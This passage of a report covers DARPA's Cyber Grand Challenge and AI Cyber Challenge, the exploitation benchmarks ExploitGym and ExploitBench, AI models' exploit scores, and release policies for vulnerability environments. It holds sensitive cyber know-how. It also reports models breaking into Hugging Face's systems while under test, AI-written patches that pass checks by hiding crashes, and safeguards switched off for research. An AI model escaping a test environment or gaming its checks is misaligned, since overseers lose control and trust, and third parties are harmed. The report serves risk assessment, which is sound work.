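Mayhem began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, and its first version built on an open-source program. ForAllSecure's team leader, Alex Rebert, told podcast host Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the contest had funded two years of research on an important product. DARPA had planned to pay funded teams $750,000 in each of two phases, and ForAllSecure then won the $2 million first prize. The company did not have to publish its system in return for any of this public money.

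ForAllSecure sold its winning system, Mayhem. CyberScoop reported in *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* that, more than a year after the final, the Pentagon awarded the company a seven-figure contract to apply the technology to military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. C4ISRNET reported a much larger deal in *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity* (2020). That deal let any US defence or intelligence organisation use the product, up to a total of $45 million, according to ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*. The company later offered a free version for GitHub projects, which let developers use Mayhem but did not give them its source code (ForAllSecure, 2022). It renamed itself Mayhem Security, and Bugcrowd, a firm that organises outside security testing, bought it in November 2025 (Bugcrowd,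 2025).

ForAllSecure had an obvious commercial reason to keep Mayhem private, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it thought publication was dangerous. Private ownership still let it decide who got the system. *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*, a news story reposted by Packet Storm, reports that the governments of China, Israel and the United States all offered the company contracts, and that it chose the American one. The same story reports that the company's founder set aside the system's offensive abilities to concentrate on defence. Shellphish could not choose who used Mechanical Phish once it was online.

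Secrecy also limited research. In the Dailydave discussion, the security researcher Dave Aitel asked whether Mayhem could find any bugs that Shellphish's open-source system could not, or whether the final score was mostly noise. Outsiders could compare what the two systems did in August 2016, but they could not run both on new programs to find out.

Less is public from the other finalists. A public CodeJitsu repository contains some scripts and other components of the team's entry, but is far from a complete system. The official archive has none of the code for Xandra, Rubeus, Jima or Crspy.

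The contest offers a precedent for openly releasing an environment built from invented software. For anyone deciding whether to release an environment today, the main precedent is what DARPA did with its programs, because those correspond to an environment, while Mayhem corresponds to a trained agent. ForAllSecure's decision to restrict Mayhem is therefore not a reason to withhold an environment. It is also a weak precedent for restricting agents, since ForAllSecure was protecting a product and Shellphish released its own system.

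### What researchers did with the programs

Three days before the final, Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) suggested that the contest's programs might be its most useful contribution. Anyone who builds a bug-finding tool needs to know how many bugs it misses. Real software is a poor test of this because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. The contest's programs came with known flaws and inputs that triggered them, and were larger and more realistic than the short snippets in older test collections.

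Few existing tools worked with DECREE, so Trail of Bits had two interns port the programs to Linux, macOS and Windows, and published them as *cb-multios*. DARPA had cited DECREE's incompatibility as a safeguard, but the port removed that safeguard before the final began. The remaining protection was that nobody relied on the programs for anything.

Researchers have continued to use the challenge programs. Reid's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC)* lists two examples, the papers on the tools QSYM (2018) and SymCC (2020). Both tools treat a program's input as an unknown and calculate which values would send the program down a particular path, while simpler tools try inputs more or less at random. GrammaTech, part of the team behind Xandra, keeps its own adapted copy of the programs, *cgc-cbs*. GrammaTech notes there that many programs come with two sets of test specifications and that the differences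 between them "aren't clear".

The programs have other limits as a benchmark. Trail of Bits was too optimistic in being highly confident that people had found all the bugs in them. In the message Stortz was replying to, Eagle counted unintended vulnerabilities in at least 5 of the 20 challenge sets that the finalists broke. If a researcher scores a tool against the challenge writers' list, a real bug missing from the list may count as a false alarm.

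The flaws also cover a narrow range. The programs are written in C and C++ and contain planted memory-handling mistakes, so a good result on them is little evidence that a tool can find, for example, badly designed password checks. Most of the flaws found in the final were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area. Eagle thought only one successful attack had properly exploited the heap, the memory that a program reserves and frees as it runs. Every program managed its heap with custom code that the systems had never seen. Real programs often share standard code for this, and a tool can be prepared for it in advance. Results on the contest's programs may therefore understate what a tool could do with the heap in ordinary software, even if the programs are easier in other ways.

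### Whether anyone misused the material

On the day of the final, the EFF, an American digital-rights group, called the contest innovative and said that it "could have been a little dangerous". It worried that someone could use such tools to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that would find new flaws as it spread. Many household devices cannot receive patches, so automatic repair would not protect them. The group wanted researchers to ask how hard it would be to turn a defensive tool into an attacking one, and what would happen if its source code leaked to a hostile government or to criminals. It proposed a conference modelled on a 1975 meeting where geneticists discussed the risks of their research, and did not call for a ban.

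The EFF thought the contest's tools posed little danger because they worked on DECREE and would need significant changes before they could attack ordinary software. This was reasonable in August 2016, but the need for changes did not hold back a team with money and expertise for long. ForAllSecure had its contract for Navy ships and aircraft within a couple of years. According to a news story reposted by Packet Storm, Mayhem found a flaw in a commercial aircraft's control software within minutes, and the manufacturer fixed it.

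The official archive and Shellphish's guide mention no attack carried out with the released material, but one would not expect to find such reports there. Even a wider absence of reports would be weak evidence that no attack occurred, because criminals seldom say which tools they used and it is usually impossible to tell from an exploit which program helped to write it. Mechanical Phish was also so hard to install that this alone might have deterred people. That deterrent is probably weaker now, since a code agent can do much of the installing and debugging.

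The EFF based its reassurance on the contest's unusual software, and asked what would happen if a later round targeted common programs. DARPA's next contest of this kind used real open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of that contest, reports that the organisers are making all seven finalists' systems public.

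## The AI Cyber Challenge, a later contest that published its systems

DARPA's next contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025. The systems again had to work without human help, but they searched real open-source projects, written in C or Java, and could use commercial language models. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The prizes came to $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works for OSTIF, an open-source security organisation that later helped disclose what the systems found.

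Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA gave the top seven $2 million each and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). These finalists included Shellphish, which had come third in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, and Trail of Bits, which had failed to qualify for it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per finalist. In the scored round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

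### Real projects with added flaws

The organisers copied 24 real projects and wrote new vulnerabilities into most of them. The projects included Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The final had 48 scored challenges containing 63 added flaws. *SoK*, written by finalists and organisers, explains that most of these flaws imitated known ones but were new, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. The 63 also included a few real flaws that the organisers had found while preparing the contest or taken from unreported results of automated testing. Eight challenges had no added flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

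A flaw written for the contest exists only in the contest's copy of the project. An input that triggers such a flaw in the altered curl has no effect on the curl on somebody's phone, so most individual solutions were about as harmless as in 2016. The systems' skill carried over to other software much more easily than in 2016, because they were working on code that attackers also study.

In some challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project for flaws. In twice as many, it received a project and a proposed change, and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Each scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to some part of the project. The organisers took the harnesses and build tools from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests over 1,000 open-source projects. A challenge had real source code, a repeatable build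 and an automatic check, which are most of the parts of an executable vulnerability environment.

The systems could not be air-gapped because they had to call language models over the internet. DARPA allowed them to connect only to the contest's server, approved model providers and whatever they needed to build the projects. It also locked the teams out of their own cloud accounts during each round.

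### Points for finding and repairing

For a PoV, a system had to supply an input that reliably crashed a harness. It did not have to control the crash or read a secret, as systems had to in the 2016 final, and it could not attack its opponents.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) values a PoV at 2 points and a patch at 6. During the round the organisers also sent out bug reports, some of them false, and a system earned 1 point for judging one correctly. It could earn more by correctly linking a PoV, a patch and a report on the same flaw, a grouping DARPA called a bundle. A system lost as many points for a wrong link as it would have earned for a correct one. DARPA wanted to reward whatever would save a project's developers work, and a patch saves them more work than a crash does.

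The score for a challenge was

score = accuracy multiplier × (PoVs + patches + report judgements + bundles)

Points for PoVs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half their initial value by the deadline. The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search Wireshark. It submits a PoV after three hours, when submissions earn 87.5 per cent of their full value, and gets 1.75 points. After six hours it submits a working patch at 75 per cent, for 4.5 points. Linking the two correctly adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. But it has also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, so only half of its six submissions were right. The multiplier is therefore 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, and the final score is about 8.79, compared with 1.75 if it had stopped after the PoV.

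The penalty was mild for a system that was wrong half the time, but it grew quickly as accuracy fell further. Theori's system lost 16.3 points to the penalty over the whole round and would have finished second without that loss.

DARPA also changed how it tested patches. In the 2016 final, it tested a patch only against the attacks that opponents launched. In AIxCC, a patch had to stop every PoV for that flaw from all seven teams and the organisers, and the project still had to pass its functional tests. Even with these tests, a verifier can confirm a crash far more reliably than a repair, and some bad patches got through. In an experiment for *SoK*, researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the contest's PoVs and asked it for patches. Its patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of them. Some patches hid the crash without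 fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

### Results of the final

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA announced the results on 8 August at DEF CON. The scores and spending below come from *SoK*.

| Place | Team | System | Score | Spending on cloud and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | $39,600 |
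| 3 | Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| 4 | All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| 5 | Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Together the systems found 54 (86 per cent) of the 63 added flaws and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. These figures are from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which originally gave the number of added flaws as 70.

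The totals combine seven systems, several of which broke down. Buttercup and RoboDuck both stopped working partway through, and Atlantis built up most of its lead after that. Not all the flaws were hard to find. In *SoK*'s tests, ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one crashes it, found 34 of the 63 without a language model. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, and *SoK* credits those mainly to language models.

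DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152 and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous, because programme manager Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, including correctly judging somebody else's report. Total spending of $359,000 implies some 2,360 successes. If all seven systems had found, patched and linked every added flaw and judged every report correctly, they would have had only about 1,400. The 2,360 therefore probably include repeated proofs of the same flaw, of which Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200.

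The winner's costs are more informative. Team Atlanta earned 171 points for patches, at no more than 6 points each, so at least 29 of its patches scored. Its total cost, including finding the flaws, was therefore at most about $3,600 per scoring patch, which is still low compared with the larger bounties.

### Flaws that nobody had planted

All seven systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, along with 11 patches. *SoK* later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched, and Woeste counts 27 candidate issues. The totals probably grew because people kept checking the results for months.

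Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, coordinated disclosure with OSTIF, which brought in the security firm Ada Logics. Ada Logics reproduced each issue before anyone reported it, because maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-written bug reports. Several reports included a patch written by one of the competing systems.

Some of the 27 turned out not to be security problems. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so an input that only causes an error is expected behavior. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, which the project had not yet fixed.

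Other projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this is because the teams had sent these projects new harnesses while Ada Logics was still checking, and the harnesses led to the same bugs. This did no harm, since it was the maintainers who found the bugs. But an author who publishes a harness for real software may reveal where an unreported flaw is, even though the harness doesn't describe the flaw.

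### What DARPA and the teams released

AIxCC's rules required competitors to publish their systems under an open-source licence, whereas the company that won in 2016 could keep its system and sell it. DARPA's guide gave the MIT licence as an example, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Teams could choose any other licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. These licences cannot exclude particular users or purposes, so the rules did not allow a gated release. Teams that trained their own models had to release those too, but did not have to release the training data.

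Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and the other three had until 24 August under Carney's schedule. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now has the semifinal and final versions of all seven systems. It also has the server software that handled submissions, the program that calculated the scores, and SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses.

The challenges took longer to release. Carney's schedule set their release for October 2025, "pending disclosure to maintainers". In March 2026 AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still carried a notice that the organisers were processing disclosures and could not yet release the benchmark data. The archive has since listed the challenges and the benchmark among its material, though it is unclear whether that covers all the data. In daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer had already mentioned a public website with partial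 details of every challenge in the final. FuzzingBrain, the project of the team that came fourth, links to what it describes as the complete collection.

DARPA thus released programs that can search any project for flaws before it released the material they had practised on. The organisers held the practice material back because it could point to particular flaws in real software that nobody had fixed yet. An author whose environment contains real code may face the same problem, since agents that practise in it can find flaws the author does not know about. DARPA delayed publication until the maintainers had been told about the flaws, and gave no reason for withholding the challenges after that.

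### Who uses the systems

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) found that all seven published systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud environment that DARPA shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines, and only about half the teams had since provided a way to run their systems locally. One of those teams, Trail of Bits, released a version for an ordinary laptop alongside its competition entry (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

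Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform called OSS-CRS, moved Atlantis to it, and then used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took in the platform in April 2026. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, whose team has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to Woeste. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a student contest in the style of AIxCC, runs on Team Atlanta's evaluation software.

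Most of the known users are therefore the original teams, working with maintainers. This fits the defence of open release in *SoK*, which accepts that the systems are dual-use but argues that they help defenders stay ahead because they repair flaws as well as find them. The argument is incomplete, because an attacker can use the systems to find flaws without repairing them, and attackers rarely appear among the known users.

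### How close a precedent it is

AIxCC is in several ways a better guide than the 2016 contest for someone releasing an environment now. Its challenges use real software projects that people rely on, and the competing systems relied heavily on language models. DARPA also committed to open release before it knew how well the systems would perform, and kept that commitment when they performed well. Someone whose environment rewards agents for triggering and patching flaws can cite AIxCC as a fairly direct precedent. Xiaomi's engineers, for example, trained their model on a similar task.

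The AI Cyber Challenge is a much weaker precedent for environments that require working exploits. DARPA gave no points for taking control of a program, so teams had little reason to build systems that could, and the release doesn't show how DARPA would have handled such a system. The Cyber Grand Challenge is a closer precedent here because it required more than a crash, and both the attacks and Shellphish's exploit-writing tool became public.

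AIxCC also avoided much of the risk of N-day vulnerabilities, because most of its added flaws had never existed outside the contest. Environments built from real code may therefore differ in how safe they are to publish.

The finalists mostly used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Someone who connects a published system to a newer model will probably get a better bug-finder than the one DARPA agreed to release. The contest stopped at crashes, but that limit offers less protection than it did in August 2025 if the newer model can also turn crashes into exploits.

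## What executable vulnerability environments contain and what agents do in them

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could stop once a program crashed. Some environments that researchers have built since then require a working exploit, and agents have improved quickly in them. In May 2026 the best model fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in one such environment. By September another model had a perfect score.

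### The parts of an environment

An environment built from the library's booking program needs the unpatched version of the program and usually its source code. It may also include a description of the flaw, such as "mishandles bookings that end before they begin", and a triggering input, in this case the booking from three o'clock to two. The agent needs tools, such as a compiler to rebuild the program and a debugger to watch it run. The verifier might check whether the agent has obtained a secret stored among the borrowers' addresses. The environment also needs a way to reset the program after a crash.

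ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, has all these parts. Wang and colleagues can give the agent the description, the triggering input and the patch, or withhold any of them. They withhold the patch by default to make the task more realistic, although someone attacking an N-day vulnerability could normally read it.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), by contrast, gives agents the patch and a short description but no triggering input. (Brumley also co-wrote a 2012 paper on Mayhem, the system that later won the 2016 contest.) SEC-bench, a benchmark for triggering and patching known flaws, has three settings for the triggering task. Agents receive the code alone, the code with a description, or both with a crash report.

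Leaving parts out of a release could make it less helpful, but agents can often recreate what is missing. Some of the flaws Wang and colleagues wanted to use had no triggering input, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and then checked them by hand.

The agent must not be able to tamper with the verifier. In ExploitBench, an agent can freely change and rebuild its own copy of the program, but the verifier runs each submission on copies that the agent cannot alter. To check a crash, the verifier runs the same input on the flawed and repaired versions. In the library's case, a booking that crashed both versions would have triggered a different bug and would not count.

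Keeping an environment working takes effort too. Programs rely on other software that keeps changing, so a package that works today may behave differently a year later. Lee and Brumley locked the versions of all the software their environments depend on, and each package takes up about 80 gigabytes. Many flaws are never packaged. For the browser part of ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidates and kept 185.

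Agents can also break out of an environment. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### From contest puzzles to working exploits

The main difference between environments is how far the agent has to get.

| Environment | Tasks | Software | Agent's goal | Verifier |
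|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo | 658 | contest puzzles | obtain the flag | checks the flag |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 real projects | trigger a known flaw | checks for a crash |
| SEC-bench | about 200 | real projects | trigger or patch a known flaw | for triggering, checks for a memory error |
| ExploitGym | 898 | real programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel | run unauthorised code | checks a secret, then AI judges review the attempt |
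| ExploitBench | 41 | one browser engine | get as close as possible to running unauthorised code | 16 automatic checks |

CTF-Dojo resembles the Cyber Grand Challenge in that its flaws were mostly written for contests and nobody relies on the software. Its puzzles come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University, keeps the archive. The puzzles cover much more than software flaws, with 228 in cryptography and only 163 in the category for exploiting compiled programs.

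CyberGym and SEC-bench are closer to the AI Cyber Challenge, except that their flaws really occurred in the projects.

ExploitGym goes further than triggering crashes and tests whether agents can exploit flaws. It has 520 tasks from 161 open-source projects, 193 tasks from the Linux kernel, and 185 tasks from V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Some of the researchers behind CyberGym joined a group at a Max Planck institute in Germany that was planning a similar test of exploitation, and CyberGym supplied most of the material for the 520 tasks. The researchers had to rebuild those programs and write a new verifier, but they did not have to collect the flaws first. So releasing an environment for triggering flaws also releases much of what someone else needs to build an exploitation environment.

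ExploitBench covers only V8 but measures progress in much more detail. Its 16 checks fall into five levels. An agent first reaches the flawed code, then triggers the flaw, gains limited control over the engine's memory, extends that control beyond the engine's internal barrier, and finally runs code of its own choosing. Lee and Brumley wanted to see where agents get stuck, which a single pass-or-fail result cannot show.

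Both exploitation benchmarks leave out part of what a real attacker has to do. Lee and Brumley point out that to turn a working exploit from their environment into a usable weapon, an attacker would also have to make it do something useful, avoid detection, and cope with not knowing exactly which version the victim runs.

### Training on contest puzzles

To find out whether practising in an environment makes a model better at security work, researchers have to train a model there and compare it with the untrained version, because better benchmark scores don't show that the practice helped. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes such an experiment.

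The researchers had two freely downloadable models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the puzzles, with at most 40 steps per attempt. The models succeeded 1,006 times, on 274 puzzles. The researchers kept at most two successes per puzzle so that easy puzzles would not dominate, and left out very long attempts. The remaining 486 trajectories are records of everything an agent did in a successful attempt. The researchers then trained three sizes of a third model, Qwen3, to imitate these trajectories.

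The researchers tested the models on three other collections of contest puzzles, after removing from CTF-Dojo three puzzles that also appeared in those collections. These results are for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Test | Level | Tasks | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | secondary school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
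| NYU CTF Bench | university | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |

The two smaller models each gained 5.6 percentage points overall, from 13.3 to 18.9 per cent and from 20.1 to 25.7 per cent. The table, which comes from an earlier version of the paper, shows a gain of 9.9 points for the largest model. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* gives a maximum gain of 11.6 points but the same final score of 31.9 per cent, so the baseline was presumably lower than in the table, at about 20.3 per cent.

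These are large gains for so few examples. The largest model improved almost steadily as the researchers added trajectories, and showed no sign of levelling off at 486. An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, trained the same models on 9,464 trajectories that a language model made up without running any software, and its largest model reached 33.4 per cent. CTF-Dojo came close with about a twentieth of the examples, which suggests that checking attempts in a running environment makes each example more useful. But Cyber-Zero still did slightly better, so a trainer who cannot get an environment can use made-up trajectories instead.

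To collect more successful trajectories, the researchers gave the models write-ups by human contestants as hints, with the flags removed. They found write-ups for 150 of the puzzles. The hints raised the share of puzzles that Qwen3-Coder solved from 23.9 to 32.5 per cent. The researchers deleted the hints from the trajectories before training, so that Qwen3 would learn to work without them.

Slightly changing the environment between attempts, for example by moving files or adding irrelevant code, helped about as much. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 puzzles in the varied environments and 169 in the fixed ones, with four attempts per puzzle. Software that generates such variations is therefore more useful to a trainer than a fixed set of tasks.

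The experiment doesn't show that training on puzzles improves exploitation of real software, because all three tests also consist of contest puzzles. The models were also weak by current standards. Even after training, the largest did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that scored 37.2 per cent. A leading model of late 2026 would probably learn less from these puzzles, since it could already solve many of them. The researchers trained the models only by imitation and left reinforcement learning for later work. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning on known flaws is a better guide to how people might use an environment like CyberGym.

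### The exploitation tests of May 2026

Papers on ExploitGym and ExploitBench both appeared in May 2026. The table gives the results for the models that appear in both.

| Model | ExploitGym: solved, mitigations off (of 898) | ExploitGym: still solved, mitigations on | ExploitBench: flaw triggered (of 41) | ExploitBench: code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 37 | 18 |
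| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

ExploitGym's limit of two hours per task was too short to show everything Claude Mythos Preview could do, since it was still solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues let it run for six hours. Across all their experiments, the models solved 239 different tasks. The figures of 45 and 21 are probably slight underestimates, because the models might have solved a few more tasks on a second attempt.

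The gap between 157 and 120 is less certain than it looks. Anthropic ran the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues, who work there, write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions. For most models, two AI judges decided whether the model had used the intended flaw, but for Claude Mythos Preview only a Claude judge did. In a check against human reviewers, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that had used some other flaw. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

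These figures are for models without their usual safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic switched off for the research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88 per cent of cases the safeguards stopped it before its first action. A model that somebody runs on their own computer has no such outside check, so GLM-5.1's low score is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's safeguards, at least for May 2026.

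ExploitBench kept the mitigations on throughout. Each model had three attempts of up to 300 steps at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley counted its best results. In the standard version, none of the eight publicly available models used a flaw to run code. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when they used OpenAI's own agent software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so on 18 flaws, or 21 including a variant in which the test software gave it occasional reminders.

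With mitigations on, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws, or 9 per cent, but 44 per cent of those in ExploitBench. In ExploitBench it had the patch and three attempts at each flaw instead of one, but the choice of flaws probably explains more of the gap. Lee and Brumley took ExploitBench's flaws from a public list of V8 exploits, and each was of a kind for which Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit. ExploitGym includes many flaws that automated testing had found, and some of these may be impossible to exploit.

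Success was fairly cheap in both. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or about $31,000 for all 898 tasks and $260 per success. An attempt by Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204 on average. At that rate, three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it used to run code.

### Scores since May

By June 2026, Epoch AI considered several older security benchmarks nearly exhausted because the best models were close to the maximum score. The top scores on CyberGym had also approached the maximum. Lee and Brumley give its best early result as 20 per cent. In June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8. Weaker models can still learn from CyberGym, but an agent that has mastered triggering known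 flaws has little left to learn from it.

ExploitBench stopped being able to measure further improvement in September, when OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100 per cent for the new model. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 about 70. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's public ranking uses the average share of the 16 checks that a model passes, so the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol fully exploited may differ from 78.5 per cent. A perfect score requires a model to run code on all 41 flaws.

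ExploitGym remains harder. OpenAI reports scores of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0 for Claude Opus 5, all without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on both benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to about 381 of the 898 tasks, compared with 157 for the best model in May. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, which may explain part of the difference, although it thinks this had little effect.

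OpenAI worried that its models had seen these old flaws during training, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. This version gave credit only for running code. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent with looser limits.

The drop from 100 to 39 per cent can't all be attributed to familiarity with the old flaws, because the agents also had to attack official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable under the test's conditions. Still, memory of old exploits can't explain a success rate of 39 per cent on flaws that were at most a few months old. The model also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

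The best current models may already exceed even these scores. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### One environment for testing and training

People usually call CTF-Dojo a training environment and the other four benchmarks, but they differ mostly in how their creators used them. The labels are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is safer to release. Lee and Brumley write that their design lets the "exact same environment setup" serve for both training and evaluation, which they regard as an advantage.

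The verifier was designed for training. With the same random settings, it always gives the same submission the same result, whereas an AI judge may not. Rewarding the same behaviour inconsistently teaches the model less. ExploitGym is less suitable by this standard because it relies on AI judges, but a trainer who would accept any break-in can leave them out.

ExploitBench's partial scores could help a trainer even more. Suppose that none of sixteen attempts at a task runs any code, but fifteen pass 6 of the 16 checks and one passes 9. The average is about 6.2, so the best attempt is 2.8 above it, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce attempts like that one. If attempts were scored only as success or failure, all sixteen would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. Most models in the May test could trigger many of the flaws but not exploit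 them, so they could have learned from partial scores.

The small number of flaws is a more serious limit, because a model trained on only 41 might largely memorise them. ExploitGym has many more, and testing models on it also produces training material. CTF-Dojo's trajectories came from 274 puzzles that models had solved. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments solved 239 tasks, so their records would make a collection of similar size, with real software instead of puzzles. AI companies restrict the use of their models' output for training other models, so CTF-Dojo avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who ignored those restrictions, or used a capable open model, could build such a collection from any of these benchmarks.

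Training on a benchmark also makes it a less reliable test, since a high score may then reflect practice on those particular flaws. Many of Wang and colleagues' tasks have no reference exploits, which they see as an advantage because models cannot have learned solutions that nobody has published. Lee and Brumley used flaws that people had already written about. Their verifier changes hidden values between runs, so an agent cannot succeed by copying numbers from a published exploit, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. An author who wants a benchmark to remain useful therefore has a reason to keep some tasks private even if publishing them would be harmless.

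## How executable vulnerability environments are released now

Developers release these environments in three main ways. In an open release, anyone can download the environment. In a gated release, the developers review each applicant and set conditions of use. In a commercial release, a company sells environments, mostly on undisclosed terms. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which both require working exploits, are open.

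### Open release

*When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The task data keep the licences of the software they came from. The benchmark has 898 tasks, but version 1.0 of the release includes only 869, and it is unclear what happened to the other 29. The release also includes the programs that run an agent on the tasks and score it, so users need little more than a model and a suitable computer.

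The legal position of ExploitBench is less clear. Lee and Brumley write that all their code and packages are available as open source, but in July 2026 their instructions on GitHub did not specify a licence. Without one, people can download the code but may have no right to modify it or pass it on. A company's lawyers might refuse to approve the code for that reason, though this would hardly keep criminals from using it.

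ExploitBench's size is a more practical obstacle, since its 41 packages together take up about three terabytes. It is otherwise easy to use. Each package contains both the flawed software and the verifier, and someone with OpenAI's or Anthropic's coding agent can start a task with a single instruction.

When Wang and colleagues announced ExploitGym in May 2026, they argued that the responsible course was to measure these abilities "rigorously and openly" so that defenders, AI companies and policymakers could make informed decisions. They add in their paper that the ethical tensions need much wider discussion, which they hope their results will make possible.

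This is a good argument for publishing results, but a weaker one for publishing the whole environment. A policymaker can learn that a model exploited 157 flaws without having a copy of them. Other researchers need the environment to check that number or test a new model, but an approval process could have given them access. The experiments themselves depended on such a process, because OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their models' safeguards only for researchers they have approved.

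Open release helps people the authors have never met. For example, a UK government collection of AI tests includes *CyberGym*. OpenReward's *CVE-Bench* repackages another research benchmark, built from 40 critical flaws in web applications, as an environment of 80 tasks under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone who releases an environment openly should expect others to repackage it for their own purposes.

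### Gated release

PostExploitBench tests what an agent can do after breaking into one computer on a network, such as moving to others. Researchers apply for access through Hugging Face, and OpenCyberRange asks them on its *PostExploitBench* page to use an institutional email address. A person reviews each application, and approval covers only the applicant's own account.

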